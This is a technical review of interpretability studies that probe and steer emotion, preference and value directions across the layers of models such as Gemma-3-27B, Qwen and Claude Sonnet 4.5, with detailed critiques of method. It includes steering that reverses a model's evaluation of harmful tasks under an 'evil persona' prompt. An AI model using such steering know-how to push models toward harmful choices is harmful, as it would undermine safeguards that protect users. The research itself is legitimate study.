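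The original story vectors were closer to the vectors for the current speaker. If they give a low reading for "sad" during the assistant's reply, the model may still represent the user as sad along the direction for the other speaker. A layer study that uses only the story vectors could miss this and conclude that the user's sadness disappears when the assistant starts to speak.

A more basic objection is that the vectors may not represent emotions at all. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the story method cannot separate an emotion from the situations that usually go with it. Stories about terrified characters contain threats, so the "terrified" vector could represent danger. The Tylenol result fits either reading. The agreement with human ratings does too, because people rate emotions that go with bad situations as unpleasant.

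The objection affects how we should describe what late layers contain, but not the finding that they combine the dose with the rest of the message. "This is dangerous" describes the situation, whereas "this is terrifying" describes a reaction to it. Texts with danger but no fear, or fear but no danger, would help to decide between the two descriptions. Examples are a hiker strolling happily across thin ice and a child hiding from a harmless shadow. Comparing the readings for such texts at every layer would show whether the vector tracks danger or fear, and whether that changes with depth.

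## At which layers can preference and value be read?

A model can represent an event as sad or frightening without having to make a choice about it, so researchers studying preference need labels that concern choices or merit. They have taken these labels from the tasks a model picks, its progress towards a goal, and ratings of replies by people or other models. The layers they report depend partly on which labels they used.

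### Predicting a model's choices

Gilg and colleagues (May 2026) trained their preference probes on utilities fitted to a model's choices between pairs of tasks. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula that links utilities to choices:

probability of choosing A over B = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ is a task's utility and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If tasks A and B have the same utility, the model picks each half the time, and if A's utility is higher by 1, the model picks A 84% of the time. In the earlier report, repeated runs on Gemma-3-27B gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals, so the preferences are fairly stable. Gemma strongly preferred maths and fiction, and avoided harmful requests.

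The probes' predictions correlated with held-out utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. The probes read the state after a single task, when the model had no alternative to compare it with, so they can't succeed by detecting a choice the model has already made between two options.

The best layer in Gemma-3-27B was about halfway through the model (layer 32 of 62). In the earlier report, the best layer in GPT-OSS-120B was also halfway through (layer 18 of 36). The best layer that Gilg and colleagues tested in Qwen-3.5-122B was 79% of the way through (layer 38 of 48).

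### Four answers to "where" in one model

Gilg and colleagues also compared the probes' directions in Gemma-3-27B and steered the model's choices. Their results support four answers about where preference is located.

| Result | Layers (of 62) |
|---|---|
| A probe can predict utility | From layer 2 (correlation about 0.6), rising smoothly |
| Probes at different layers have similar directions | From about layer 26 |
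| A probe predicts held-out utilities best | Layer 32 |
| Steering changes which task the model chooses | Layers 17 to 26, with a peak at 23 |

The layer-2 result shows only that the early state contains something correlated with utility. By then, attention can already have moved information about words like "bribe" or "equation" to the last token. Since Gemma avoids harmful requests and often chooses maths tasks, a probe could predict many of its choices from the topic alone. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that the model has evaluated anything by layer 2.

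Gilg and colleagues found that any two probe directions from the later layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and neighbouring ones at least 0.8. Early directions were nearly perpendicular to late ones, and early probes predicted poorly when applied to late states. The model therefore keeps evaluative information in a consistent form from about layer 26, but it may have computed some of it earlier.

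The curve is nearly flat around layer 32, with only a slight peak there. In a comparison with Qwen, Gilg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.874 for Gemma at layer 23, the layer they steered. This is as high as their main result for layer 32, so preference is not noticeably harder to read at layer 23.

The fourth answer comes from an experiment that added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. At layer 23, changing the strength from −6% to +6% of the typical size of a state raised the chance that Gemma chose the steered task from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The method worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, making a task less attractive to Gemma was much easier than making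 it more attractive, possibly because Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly.

Steering and probing peak at different layers partly because they involve different tokens. Gilg and colleagues steered the activations on the words of the tasks but trained the probe on the token that closes the user's message. By layer 32, attention may already have copied the relevant information from the task words, so steering those words has little effect even though a probe at the closing token works well.

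A steering vector added at layer 17 stays in the residual stream, so it may not take effect until layer 23. Steering at layer 40 can't change anything that attention copied from the task words at layer 25, so the decline in steering's effect after layer 26 is good evidence that the task words matter less from then on. The weak effect before layer 17 is harder to interpret, because Gilg and colleagues steered each layer with its own probe direction. If an early direction mostly tracks topic, adding it may do little even if the layer matters for the choice.

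In a patching experiment, Gilg and colleagues ran a pair of tasks in one order, copied the model's state at the closing token, and pasted it into a run with the order reversed. If this state records a choice of "the second task", the model should switch to the task that is now second. Patching had almost no effect up to layer 24. The choice flipped more than half the time at layers 28 to 34, and almost never from layer 35 onwards.

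The model probably evaluates the tasks at the tokens that describe them up to about layer 26, gathers the result at the closing token, and uses it by layer 35. A probe can still predict utility at layer 59, but replacing the closing token's state stops changing the choice long before that layer. Utility information is therefore readable in the last third of the model, but it seems to come too late to affect this choice.

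The state at the closing token apparently encodes the position of the preferred task as well as the preference itself. In a smaller test that patched all layers at once, the choice flipped 84% of the time. It still flipped 31% of the time when Gilg and colleagues replaced both tasks in the second run with unrelated ones.

The choice of layer may also explain why the earlier report found a much weaker steering effect. It used the direction from layer 31, where the probe was most accurate, and shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points. It also used a lower steering strength and pairs on which Gemma was undecided, so the layer isn't the only difference. But layer 31 is outside the range where steering later proved most effective, and a researcher who tested only that layer would have concluded that the direction has little effect on choices.

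The steering results are for Gemma alone. In Qwen-3.5-122B, steering with the probe's direction barely changed choices at any of six layers.

### Separating an evaluation from a description

A probe that predicts preferences may only be detecting what the tasks are about. In the earlier report, on topics left out of training, predictions from probes on Gemma's states had a correlation of 0.82 with utility, compared with 0.35 for a small sentence encoder. Gilg and colleagues later used a stronger encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which also did worse than the models' own states.

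The base version of Gemma is a more revealing comparison because it has not yet been trained as an assistant that refuses harmful requests. In the earlier report, probes on its states predicted the assistant version's utilities with a correlation of 0.63, and layer 31 was again the best. Much of the information the probes use must therefore come from ordinary knowledge about the tasks. Assistant training improved the predictions most for safety-related topics, maths and coding. It may have turned descriptive information into an evaluation, or made the relevant descriptions easier to read.

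Changing the model's preferences while keeping the task the same is a better test than comparing accuracies. When Gilg and colleagues added sentences like "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt, changes in the probe's reading for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. For maths problems about cheese, where the model may like the subject but dislike the type of task, the correlation was still 0.86 to 0.88.

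A model might detect "adore" and "cheese" and combine them without evaluating anything, so Gilg and colleagues also hid the relevant preference in a ten-sentence biography that they gave to Gemma. They changed one sentence from an interest to a dislike, such as from being fascinated by TED talks on AI to finding them dull, and calculated how much the probe's reading changed for each of 50 tasks. The task that matched the changed sentence had the largest difference in 36 of 40 comparisons.

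### The persona test

In the persona test, Gilg and colleagues changed the model's character instead of a single interest. They had a language model rewrite each of 500 harmful requests as a harmless one on the same topic. For each request, they wrote a compliant reply into the assistant's turn and read Gemma's layer-32 probe at the end of it. They did this once without a persona prompt and once with a prompt telling Gemma to be a character who enjoys cruelty. The table shows the average reading for harmful requests minus the average for their harmless counterparts.

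| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's states, layer 32 | −4.52 | +1.15 | +5.67 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | +2.22 |

Gilg and colleagues fitted a direction without any persona prompt. Gemma represents the harmful tasks as worse along this direction when it acts as an assistant, and as better when it plays the evil character. The encoder did not show this reversal, although it processed the same conversations, including the persona prompt.

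However, the encoder's gap shrank by about two-thirds, so some of the change in Gemma's reading could come from the content of the conversation. The extra 3.45 points are therefore better evidence of evaluation than the change of sign alone. The encoder's readings for true and false statements also reversed when a prompt required lies, which shows that its probe can flip too.

A prompt for Aura, an AI character that believes it has experiences, narrowed Gemma's gap but did not reverse it, so not all persona prompts produce the flip.

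The main weakness of the persona test is that the gap flipped cleanly in only one of four settings, Gemma at the end of the assistant's turn. In Qwen at the same point, and in both models at the end of the user's message, the gap narrowed towards zero but didn't cross it. Gemma may not have fully adopted the role by the end of the user's message. In one open-ended test, it refused to play the evil character at all, whereas the written reply in the persona test had already committed it to the role. This wouldn't explain why Qwen's gap didn't flip after the same kind of reply.

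Another result supports the view that different characters partly share a direction. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that only reproduced the assistant's preferences should correlate slightly negatively with the persona's utilities. The assistant's probe instead predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. This prediction is still weak, and it may be fragile because the earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for the same character, using a probe at a neighbouring layer and token.

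The shared direction may also depend on how the model acquires the character. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, probes trained on the ordinary assistant had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and probes trained on the sadist had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's.

Steering with the direction could make the evil character choose harmless tasks, which suggests that the direction tracks preference rather than obedience to the persona prompt. But it may still represent something broader than a preference between tasks. The same probe gave clearly different readings for true and false statements, 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma, and prompts to lie reversed the difference. A general representation of what is appropriate to produce in the current role would fit both results.

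The persona test doesn't establish which layers contain an evaluation. The flip was found at layer 32, while the strongest steering results used the direction from layer 23. Gilg and colleagues also compared how well probes trained on one persona worked on another at five layers between 25 and 53, and the average correlation stayed near 0.44. Repeating the flip test from layer 2 upwards would show where the probe's output starts to follow the model's preferences instead of the content of the task.

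### Whether an attempt is going well

A model may also evaluate its own progress. Jiang and colleagues (June 2026) fitted a value axis in Qwen3-8B to measure how likely the model's current approach is to achieve its goal.

Jiang and colleagues built the value axis from 300 conversations in which an assistant plays a game. It rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and the only feedback is +1 or −1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the assistant's turns in Qwen's style, so that the researchers could control when the assistant discovered the rule. They used the first paragraph it wrote after the discovery, such as "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", where the dash satisfies the rule. The axis is the average state over the tokens after the dash minus the average over the tokens before it.

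The axis settles into a new direction after layer 13. At layers 21 and 22 (of 36), it separated the two groups of tokens with an AUC above 0.95 on 25 rules that Jiang and colleagues hadn't used to build it.

The high AUC could reflect position in the paragraph rather than value. Tokens after the rule is satisfied always come later in the paragraph than tokens before it, including for the held-out rules, so a direction that tracked position could also score well. Comparing the same positions in paragraphs that never satisfy the rule would help exclude this explanation.

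Tasks without this problem give better evidence. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen attempt 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, then asked it whether each answer was correct. The reading on the axis just before Qwen replied separated confident cases from unconfident ones with an AUC above 0.75. The reading also dropped sharply during the solutions, just before Qwen changed course with phrases like "Wait".

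Results on computer code are harder to reconcile with the definition of value. The axis gave correct solutions higher readings than versions with shuffled lines, bugs or syntax errors. It also gave lower readings to versions in which Jiang and colleagues had only replaced the variable names with single letters. These renamed versions still work, yet they were easier to tell from the originals than the buggy versions were. The axis may therefore partly track how normal or readable the code looks.

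Value in this sense also differs from a preference for an option. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word from a list and examined ten of them in detail. The share of trials in which that word had the highest value reading rose from 24% to 36% when the word was in the assistant's reply, but hardly changed (19% to 20%) when it was in the user's list.

They compared the value axis with a second direction, the boundary axis, built by subtracting states for the paragraph where the assistant discovers the rule from states for the next paragraph. At layer 19, the trained word's reading on the boundary axis rose in both the reply and the user's list. In the original model, steering a listed word along the boundary axis raised the chance that the model chose it from 38% to 44%, while steering along the value axis did not raise it. Two nearby layers can therefore give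 different "value" directions, one closer to how desirable an option is and the other closer to the model's confidence in what it is doing.

Real prompts from the website Chatbot Arena show the same difference. The question "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* were among the prompts with the lowest value readings. Requests to extract facts from a text in a fixed format had the highest. A low reading may mean only that a request has no clear criterion for success, not that the model dislikes it. The base model did not show these patterns, so they probably come from later training.

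### Emotion vectors and 64 activities

Sofroniew and colleagues studied preference using emotion vectors they had built from stories. After measuring how much Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred each of 64 activities, they asked it "How would you feel about" each one and measured how active the emotion vectors were on the activity's words in the middle layers.

The reading for "blissful" correlated with the activities' preference scores at r = 0.71, and the reading for "hostile" at r = −0.74. Valence seems to be the main factor, since emotions that a language model rated as more positive had higher correlations with preference (r = 0.76).

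Part of this relationship comes from the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable activities. The 64 activities include eight that Sofroniew and colleagues class as unsafe, such as planning a terrorist attack, and eight they class as misaligned, such as deceiving the model's creators. Nearly all of these have low preference scores and low "blissful" readings. Without these 16 activities, the correlation for "blissful", recalculated from the published table, falls from 0.71 to about 0.49.

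The emotional tone of an activity helps to predict the model's preference for it, but the two are not the same, and some activities don't fit the pattern at all. "Work on something you find genuinely boring" has almost the same "blissful" reading as being genuinely thanked, but its preference score is less than half as high. The model's favourite activity, admitting when it is uncertain or might be wrong, has one of the lower readings among the activities it likes.

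In the steering test, Sofroniew and colleagues added an emotion vector to the words of half the activities and left the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 Elo points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time against another would be chosen 77% of the time after the first shift and 15% of the time after the second. Across 35 emotions, the vectors whose readings correlated more strongly with preference also had larger steering effects (r = 0.85).

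These shifts may partly reflect a change in how the model interprets the activity. Each added vector was half as long as a typical state, which is about eight times the strength used on Gemma, relative to state length. At this strength, the "blissful" vector made Claude describe defrauding elderly people as "making someone's day brighter". At a lower strength, Claude still recognised the activity as fraud but called it "delightful and heartwarming". A rise in preference at the lower strength would be easier to interpret as a change in evaluation.

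In an appendix, Sofroniew and colleagues repeated both tests across layers for "blissful" and "hostile". The correlations with preference changed little, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. They suggest that attention in these layers may pick out the preferred option by the valence represented at its words.

In both Gemma and Claude, researchers could read something related to preference at many layers, but changing it at the words of an option had a strong effect only within a limited range of layers. This agreement is more convincing because the directions came from very different data, one from choices between tasks and the other from stories about emotions. The agreement covers only steering at the words of the options, and readers can't compare the two ranges exactly without layer numbers for Claude.

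### Preferences that belong to someone else

Probes trained on public datasets of preferred and rejected replies have layer profiles similar to Gemma's. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) tested models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* and found that accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers. They recommend layers between half and two-thirds of the way through a model.

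Probe accuracy depended more on the dataset than on the model. It levelled off at about 60% on HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons, and exceeded 75% on Nectar, whose rankings come from GPT-4. Human annotators agreed with one another on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs, so the probes' accuracy there was close to the rate of human agreement.

Sinha and colleagues found that preference labels were easiest to read in either the early-middle or the middle-late layers of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The training method also affected how readable the labels were. DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, made the labels harder to read in Llama-3.2-3B, but the model's score on MT-Bench, which tests answer quality, rose slightly from 6.33 to 6.45. A model's answers can therefore improve without the labelled preference becoming easier to read.

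Such a probe may be tracking the quality of a text rather than what the model would choose. The clearest evidence comes from the smallest models. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked Qwen3-0.6B to judge pairs of replies from Nectar, it agreed with the labels 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing, while a probe on its states agreed with them 75.3% of the time. The model's states contained information about which reply was better, but its answers did not reflect it.

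A small model may also fail because it can't follow the instructions for judging. Automatically improving the prompt didn't help Qwen3-0.6B, so poor wording is a less likely explanation, but this doesn't rule out a general lack of ability. Larger models were much better judges on Nectar, with Qwen3-14B agreeing with the labels 89.9% of the time. Because such a model mostly chooses the text labeled better, a probe trained on the labels can't distinguish text quality from the model's own choice. The remaining tenth of pairs, where the model's choice and the label differ, would be useful for separating the two.

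Training a model as an assistant can also change whose preferences are readable. Galatolo and Beloucif found that, on standard datasets, the average hidden states for better and worse replies were up to 40% further apart after this training. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, the averages were clearly separate in the base version of Llama 3.2 1B but much closer together in the assistant version. A layer where one group's preferences are easy to read may therefore be of little use for reading another group's, even in the same model.

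## Does the model use the information where it can be read?

Researchers can repeat steering, patching or ablation at every layer and compare the resulting curve of effects with a probe's accuracy at each layer. But the curve also depends on how they change the hidden state, by how much, and at which token positions.

### Running an intervention at every layer

In a steering sweep, researchers usually fit a new direction at each layer, because directions change between layers, and then steer one layer at a time. States tend to get longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length is a weaker push in later layers. A common correction scales the push to the length of the state:

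h ← h + a × (length of h) × v

Wang and colleagues set a to 0.12 and steered each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B towards joy, using a separate emotion classifier to rate the replies. Steering layer 18 raised the average probability of joy by 0.19. Steering any of the first six or last three layers had almost no effect.

A weak steering effect may be due to the direction rather than the layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares directions at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best as a probe had only 21 to 64% as much steering effect as the difference of means. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective. A sweep that steers with probe weights could therefore make a layer look unimportant when a difference of means would have worked there.

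Activation patching starts from two prompts, such as one with good news and a neutral version of it. Researchers copy a state from the good-news run into the neutral run and compute

patch score = (patched output − neutral output) / (good-news output − neutral output)

If the valence score is 5 after good news, 1 after the neutral message and 4 after patching, the patch score is 0.75. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, notes that scores can fall below 0 or above 1, because a patch can push the output the wrong way or overshoot.

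Some patch scores follow from the architecture alone. Patching every position at any one layer reproduces the good-news output and so gives a score of 1. Patching only the last token after the last layer also gives 1, because the next-token prediction depends on nothing else. Replacing the input vector of "received" with that of "accepted" is the same as changing the word in the prompt. A high score at an outcome word in an early layer may therefore show only that the word affects the output, not that the model has already evaluated it.

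Ablating a direction, which sets the reading along it to zero, can change the model's states more than is needed to remove the valence. Suppose pleasant texts have a reading of 52 and unpleasant ones 48. Setting the reading to zero moves every state by about 50. Replacing it with the average, 50, also removes the difference between pleasant and unpleasant texts, but moves each state by only 2.

### How interventions mislead

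All three methods can create states that the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of one natural state, (1, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states in language models, including after interventions that only shifted states along an average difference.

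Unnatural internal states are harmless if the unnatural part has no effect on later layers. But they can falsely confirm a proposed mechanism if they produce the expected output through a pathway that natural states never use.

Large doses make this more likely. If the average states for pleasant and unpleasant texts differ by 10 along a direction, adding 200 moves the state by twenty times the natural difference. Researchers can check whether the effect appears at a dose near 10, and whether adding a random vector of the same length has a similar effect.

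Even if the model has no second copy of the information, a null result from changing a single layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because later layers may undo the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model with the weights of a happiness probe at one early layer and measured the effect with probes at later layers. The effect disappeared within a few layers, and the model's behaviour didn't change. Steering a range of layers made the effect last until the output. The paper attributes the fading to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a change.

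The best position to patch also changes with depth. Patching an outcome word can work in early layers and stop working once attention has copied the outcome to other positions, while patching the last token has no effect until the information arrives there. A sweep limited to one position could miss either stage. In Gemma-3-27B, for example, the layer ranges differ for the task words and the closing token.

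### Pain, pleasure and the choice of a digit

Bianco and Shiller (February 2026) combined probing with all three interventions in a single decision task. In their game, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B receives as many points as the digit it chooses. Some prompts attach pain to 3, and others attach pleasure to 2, so that the model has to give up a point to get the pleasure. The prompts give the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or as one of eight descriptions, from "extremely mild" upwards.

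They first sampled the model's choices 50 times at each intensity. The table shows the numbers of valid answers.

| Condition | Chose 1 | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Pain on 3, numbers | 4 | 494 | 0 |
| Pain on 3, descriptions | 4 | 393 | 2 |
| Pleasure on 2, numbers | 7 | 486 | 4 |
| Pleasure on 2, descriptions | 2 | 1 | 397 |

The model avoided even the mildest pain almost every time, so there is little sign that it weighed the amount of pain against the point it gave up. For pleasure, the format mattered more than the intensity. The model nearly always gave up a point when the pleasure's intensity was given as a number, but almost never when it was described in words.

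Bianco and Shiller probed the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. The probes separated pain from pleasure perfectly from layers 0 and 1 onwards (an AUC of 1.00, against 0.74 for word counts). The scores come from the prompts the probes were trained on, so they are not evidence of evaluation.

They also probed for intensity. At the last token, the best R² values for numbered intensity were 0.64 to 0.83, but these scores also come from the training prompts. For the descriptions, the best rank correlations were 0.71 to 0.86. Each correlation covers only eight descriptions, so it must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and correcting for the choice of the best layer would raise that threshold. The evidence that the model represents degrees of pain is therefore weak.

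For the interventions, Bianco and Shiller measured the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3", which was 1.25 without intervention. They computed a valence direction at each site by subtracting the average pain state from the average pleasure state. The table shows their results for the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token.

| Intervention | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Add 200 × valence direction | +0.94 |
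| Subtract 200 × valence direction | −1.56 |
| Add 200 × unembedding direction ("2" minus "3") | +49.8 |
| Subtract 200 × unembedding direction | −59.2 |
| Replace the state with a class average | 0 |
| Ablate the valence direction | −0.125 |

When the model chose between 2 and 3, adding the valence direction raised the probability of 2 from 0.78 to 0.90, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. These changes are large, but they required the largest dose in the experiment. At small doses, the valence direction had only 2 to 3% of the effect of the unembedding direction, which changed the margin by about 0.41 per unit. The unembedding result shows that the hook and the measurement worked, and that a change at this site could reach the output.

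It is hard to say whether the valence direction shifted the model's choices in the expected direction. Both kinds of prompt are meant to favour option 2, by attaching pain to 3 or pleasure to 2, so changing a pain state into a pleasure state has no obvious effect on the margin. In the behavioural test, the model chose 2 more often with pain than with pleasure, because described pleasures rarely led it to choose 2. If the valence direction controlled that difference, adding it should lower the margin rather than raise it. The prediction would be clear if both kinds of prompt attached their state to option 3, because pain should then make 3 less appealing and pleasure should make it more appealing.

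This design could also explain why swapping in a class average had no effect. Another possible reason is that information about the choice hadn't yet reached the last token by layer 15, a little over a third of the way through the model. Layers 14 and 15, which Bianco and Shiller call "late", are the last two of the 16 layers examined, and 26 more follow.

The effect also varies erratically across layers. Adding the direction raised the margin by 0.63 at layer 12, lowered it by 0.69 at layer 13, and raised it by 1.19 at layer 14. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the model represents the decision along a different direction at layer 13. But they computed a separate valence direction for each layer, so a rotation of the valence representation alone wouldn't reverse the effect. With such large additions, the reversal could also come from disrupting the model's internal state. They didn't steer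 with random directions, which would have shown how much an arbitrary vector of this size moves the margin.

Valence steering had the largest effect at the attention output of layer 14, where it changed the margin by up to +2.00 or −2.19. To find out which of the layer's 16 attention heads were responsible, Bianco and Shiller replaced head outputs with the average output for pleasure or for pain. The pleasure and pain margins differed by 0.188 when they replaced the outputs of all the heads, by 0.063 for head 2 or head 3 alone, and not at all for head 0 or head 1 alone. They conclude that the effect is distributed across heads.

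These differences are too small to support a map of the heads. Nearly all the reported margins are multiples of 0.0625, which matches the spacing between numbers from 8 to 16 in bfloat16, a low-precision format common in language models. An effect of 0.063 is therefore one step. Swapping the whole attention output should do nearly the same as swapping all 16 heads, but the first gave a difference of 0.063 and the second gave 0.188. Because two such similar interventions differ by two steps, the one-step effects of single heads are hard to interpret.

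The number of prompts may also have been very small. Bianco and Shiller used 19 steering strengths and report 38 data points for the correlations between steering strength and choice, which would correspond to two prompts. The average, minimum and maximum margins after the swap were all exactly 1.25, which also suggests little variety. Bianco and Shiller acknowledge that several of the patching and ablation results come from small prompt sets and have no measures of uncertainty.

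The internal measurements don't match the behaviour they are meant to explain. A margin of 1.25 implies that the model would choose 3 over 2 about 22% of the time, but it never chose 3 in 498 valid answers about numbered pain. The prompt format may explain the difference. Bianco and Shiller note that the second-to-last token is often the "3" in "1, 2, or 3", so the prompts seem to have ended without the markers that normally precede a chat model's reply. If the behavioural test included those markers, the interventions tested the model under different conditions.

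The experiment shows that a strong push along a pleasure-minus-pain direction can change the relative probability of two digits, but not that the model uses valence at layer 15 to choose between them. A much better test would be to repeat the experiment with more prompts, across all 42 layers, and with pushes no larger than the natural difference between the classes.

### Bad news early and good news late

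Venkatesh (May 2026) patched 100 good-news pairs and 100 bad-news pairs in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each pair contains an emotional message and a neutral one, such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" and "I just received an email about my PhD program today". For each pair, Venkatesh recorded the layer where patching most affected the anchor-word score.

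The peaks for bad news were at 14 to 27% of the model's depth, and those for good news were at 53 to 66%. Bad news also peaked earlier within separate topics. The difference was highly significant in all three models for academic and personal news, but weaker for career news, with p-values of 0.032, 0.0017 and 0.069.

Venkatesh suggests that models might detect bad outcomes quickly, much as people tend to react faster to threats than to rewards, or that words like "rejected" and "denied" might be easier to recognise without context. The early peaks fit the second explanation well, since patching an outcome word in an early layer is close to replacing the word. The peaks don't show that the model has finished evaluating the news by that layer.

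The valence flip test was supposed to rule out keyword detection. For each situation, it checks whether good news raises the score and bad news lowers it. *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, Venkatesh's earlier write-up with 50 pairs per condition, gives enough detail to check what this adds:

| Model | Good news raises the score | Bad news lowers it | Product | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
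| Llama-3.2-1B | 92% | 78% | 72% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 94% | 85% | 84% |

The flip rates are almost exactly the products of the two accuracies, as we would expect if the two successes were independent. In the larger study, the rates were 69%, 80% and 85%, again close to those products. The test therefore adds little information beyond how often the model gets each sign right. A system that recognised only the words "accepted" and "rejected" could also pass, so the test helps rule out topic detection but not keyword detection.

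The rule for choosing the peak layer matters even more. Bad news lowers the score, so a patch that transfers bad news has a negative effect. If the peak is defined as the largest signed value, it will fall at a layer where the patch does little or has the opposite effect. At the last token, the effects of bad news might be 0 at layer 2, −1 at layer 8 and −4 at layer 14. The largest absolute effect is at layer 14, but the largest signed value is at layer 2. Good news with effects of 0, 1 and 4 at the same layers would peak at layer 14 by either measure. A signed maximum could therefore produce the reported pattern even if the model processed both kinds of news at the same depth.

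Venkatesh's descriptions leave it unclear whether the patch effects are signed or absolute values. The heat maps use a signed scale, with brighter cells for larger positive effects and darker cells for smaller or negative ones. But in the earlier write-up, the "max patch effect" for bad news had correlations of −0.64 and −0.80 with the score gap, so larger effects went with more negative gaps. This is easier to explain if the effects are absolute values. Recomputing the peaks with the patch score defined above would settle the matter, because dividing by the gap makes a successful transfer positive for both kinds of news.

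Another problem is that the correlations for good news were only 0.07 and 0.19. Patching the last token after the last layer must transfer the entire gap, so the largest effect over all layers and positions can't be smaller than the gap. The two should therefore be closely related. The low correlations suggest that the analysis either averaged over positions or didn't match the last tokens of the two prompts.

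A mismatch is plausible because the prompts have different lengths. "My contract renewal came through this week" has 7 words, its good-news version has 9 and its bad-news version has 12. If the code pairs words by counting from the start, the neutral prompt's last word receives the state at "significant" from "a significant pay increase", or at "I" from "and I was let go". In late layers, these states mostly predict the next word of an unfinished sentence. Bad-news prompts are longer than good-news prompts in two of the three published examples, so this error could weaken late effects more for bad-news prompts and shift their peaks to earlier layers. Matching the prompts token by token would remove the problem.

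Steering provides better evidence that these models represent valence in middle layers. Venkatesh added a good-news direction to 50 neutral prompts at the layer where patching had its strongest effect for good news. At a strength of +10, 92 to 100% of the prompts moved towards positive valence, and at −10, 70 to 84% moved towards negative valence. But steering at the same strength had very different effects across models. In Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the score by 4.43 on average, compared with 2.74 for actual good news. In Qwen2.5-3B, it raised the score by 1.13, compared with 6.95 for actual good news.

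Subtracting the good-news direction also lowered valence at layers that were supposed to matter mainly for good news. Steering along the bad-news direction at the early layers gave inconsistent results, which Venkatesh describes as strongly inverted in Llama and weaker and flatter in the Qwen models. An inverted curve may just mean that adding the bad-news direction lowers the score, as it should. The flat curves are harder to reconcile with an early, controllable representation of bad news, especially since Qwen2.5-3B responds more strongly to actual bad news than to good news.

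The attention-head results don't provide clear support either. In the earlier write-up, a few heads at layers 4 and 10 accounted for most of the effect of one good-news message in Llama, while the effect of one bad-news message in Qwen was spread over many heads and layers. The two cases differ in both model and valence, so we can't tell which explains the difference. In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert studied models that rewrite a text with the opposite sentiment. They found that specific attention heads mainly preserve the input's sentiment, while changing it involves both attention and MLP layers. The components that matter may therefore depend on the model's task as well as the text's valence.

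An independent pilot found a different asymmetry. In *Emotion Geometry in LLMs*, Camporese steered Qwen3-8B along a valence direction at different layers and scored the model's output with a sentiment classifier. Positive steering worked best at layers 12 to 16 of 36, faded by layer 20 and seemed to reverse after that. Negative steering worked both earlier and later than positive steering, from layer 8 to layer 20.

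The pilot's layer sweep used only four prompts and a fixed dose, and its apparent reversal may only reflect steering that had no effect. Camporese gives the peak as a sentiment score of about +0.75, not as a change from unsteered text. If prompts like "I walked home alone through the city" already lead to gloomy stories, the score will stay negative wherever positive steering does nothing, which looks like a reversal. Subtracting the unsteered score from the steered score at each layer would distinguish a real reversal from no effect.

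There may be a difference in depth between good and bad news, but so far this is less certain than the more basic finding that changing a valence direction in the middle layers can change the tone of a reply.

### What intervention curves add to probe curves

These tests are most clearly useful for finding the layer at which changing a readable property stops having an effect. In Camporese's pilot, positive steering stopped working around layer 20, which could not be predicted from the valence probe's accuracy because it had levelled off at about 95% by layer 12.

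Wang and colleagues measured both curves in three models that process text, audio and images. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Most accurate probe | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | Layer 27 | Layer 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | Layer 25 | Layer 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | Layer 10 | Layer 19 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best steering layer consistently lies between about half and three-quarters of the way through a model. The evidence for MiniCPM is weak, because steering it towards joy at four layers at once raised the probability of joy by only 0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero. If steering hardly works in a model, which layer appears to work best may be mostly noise.

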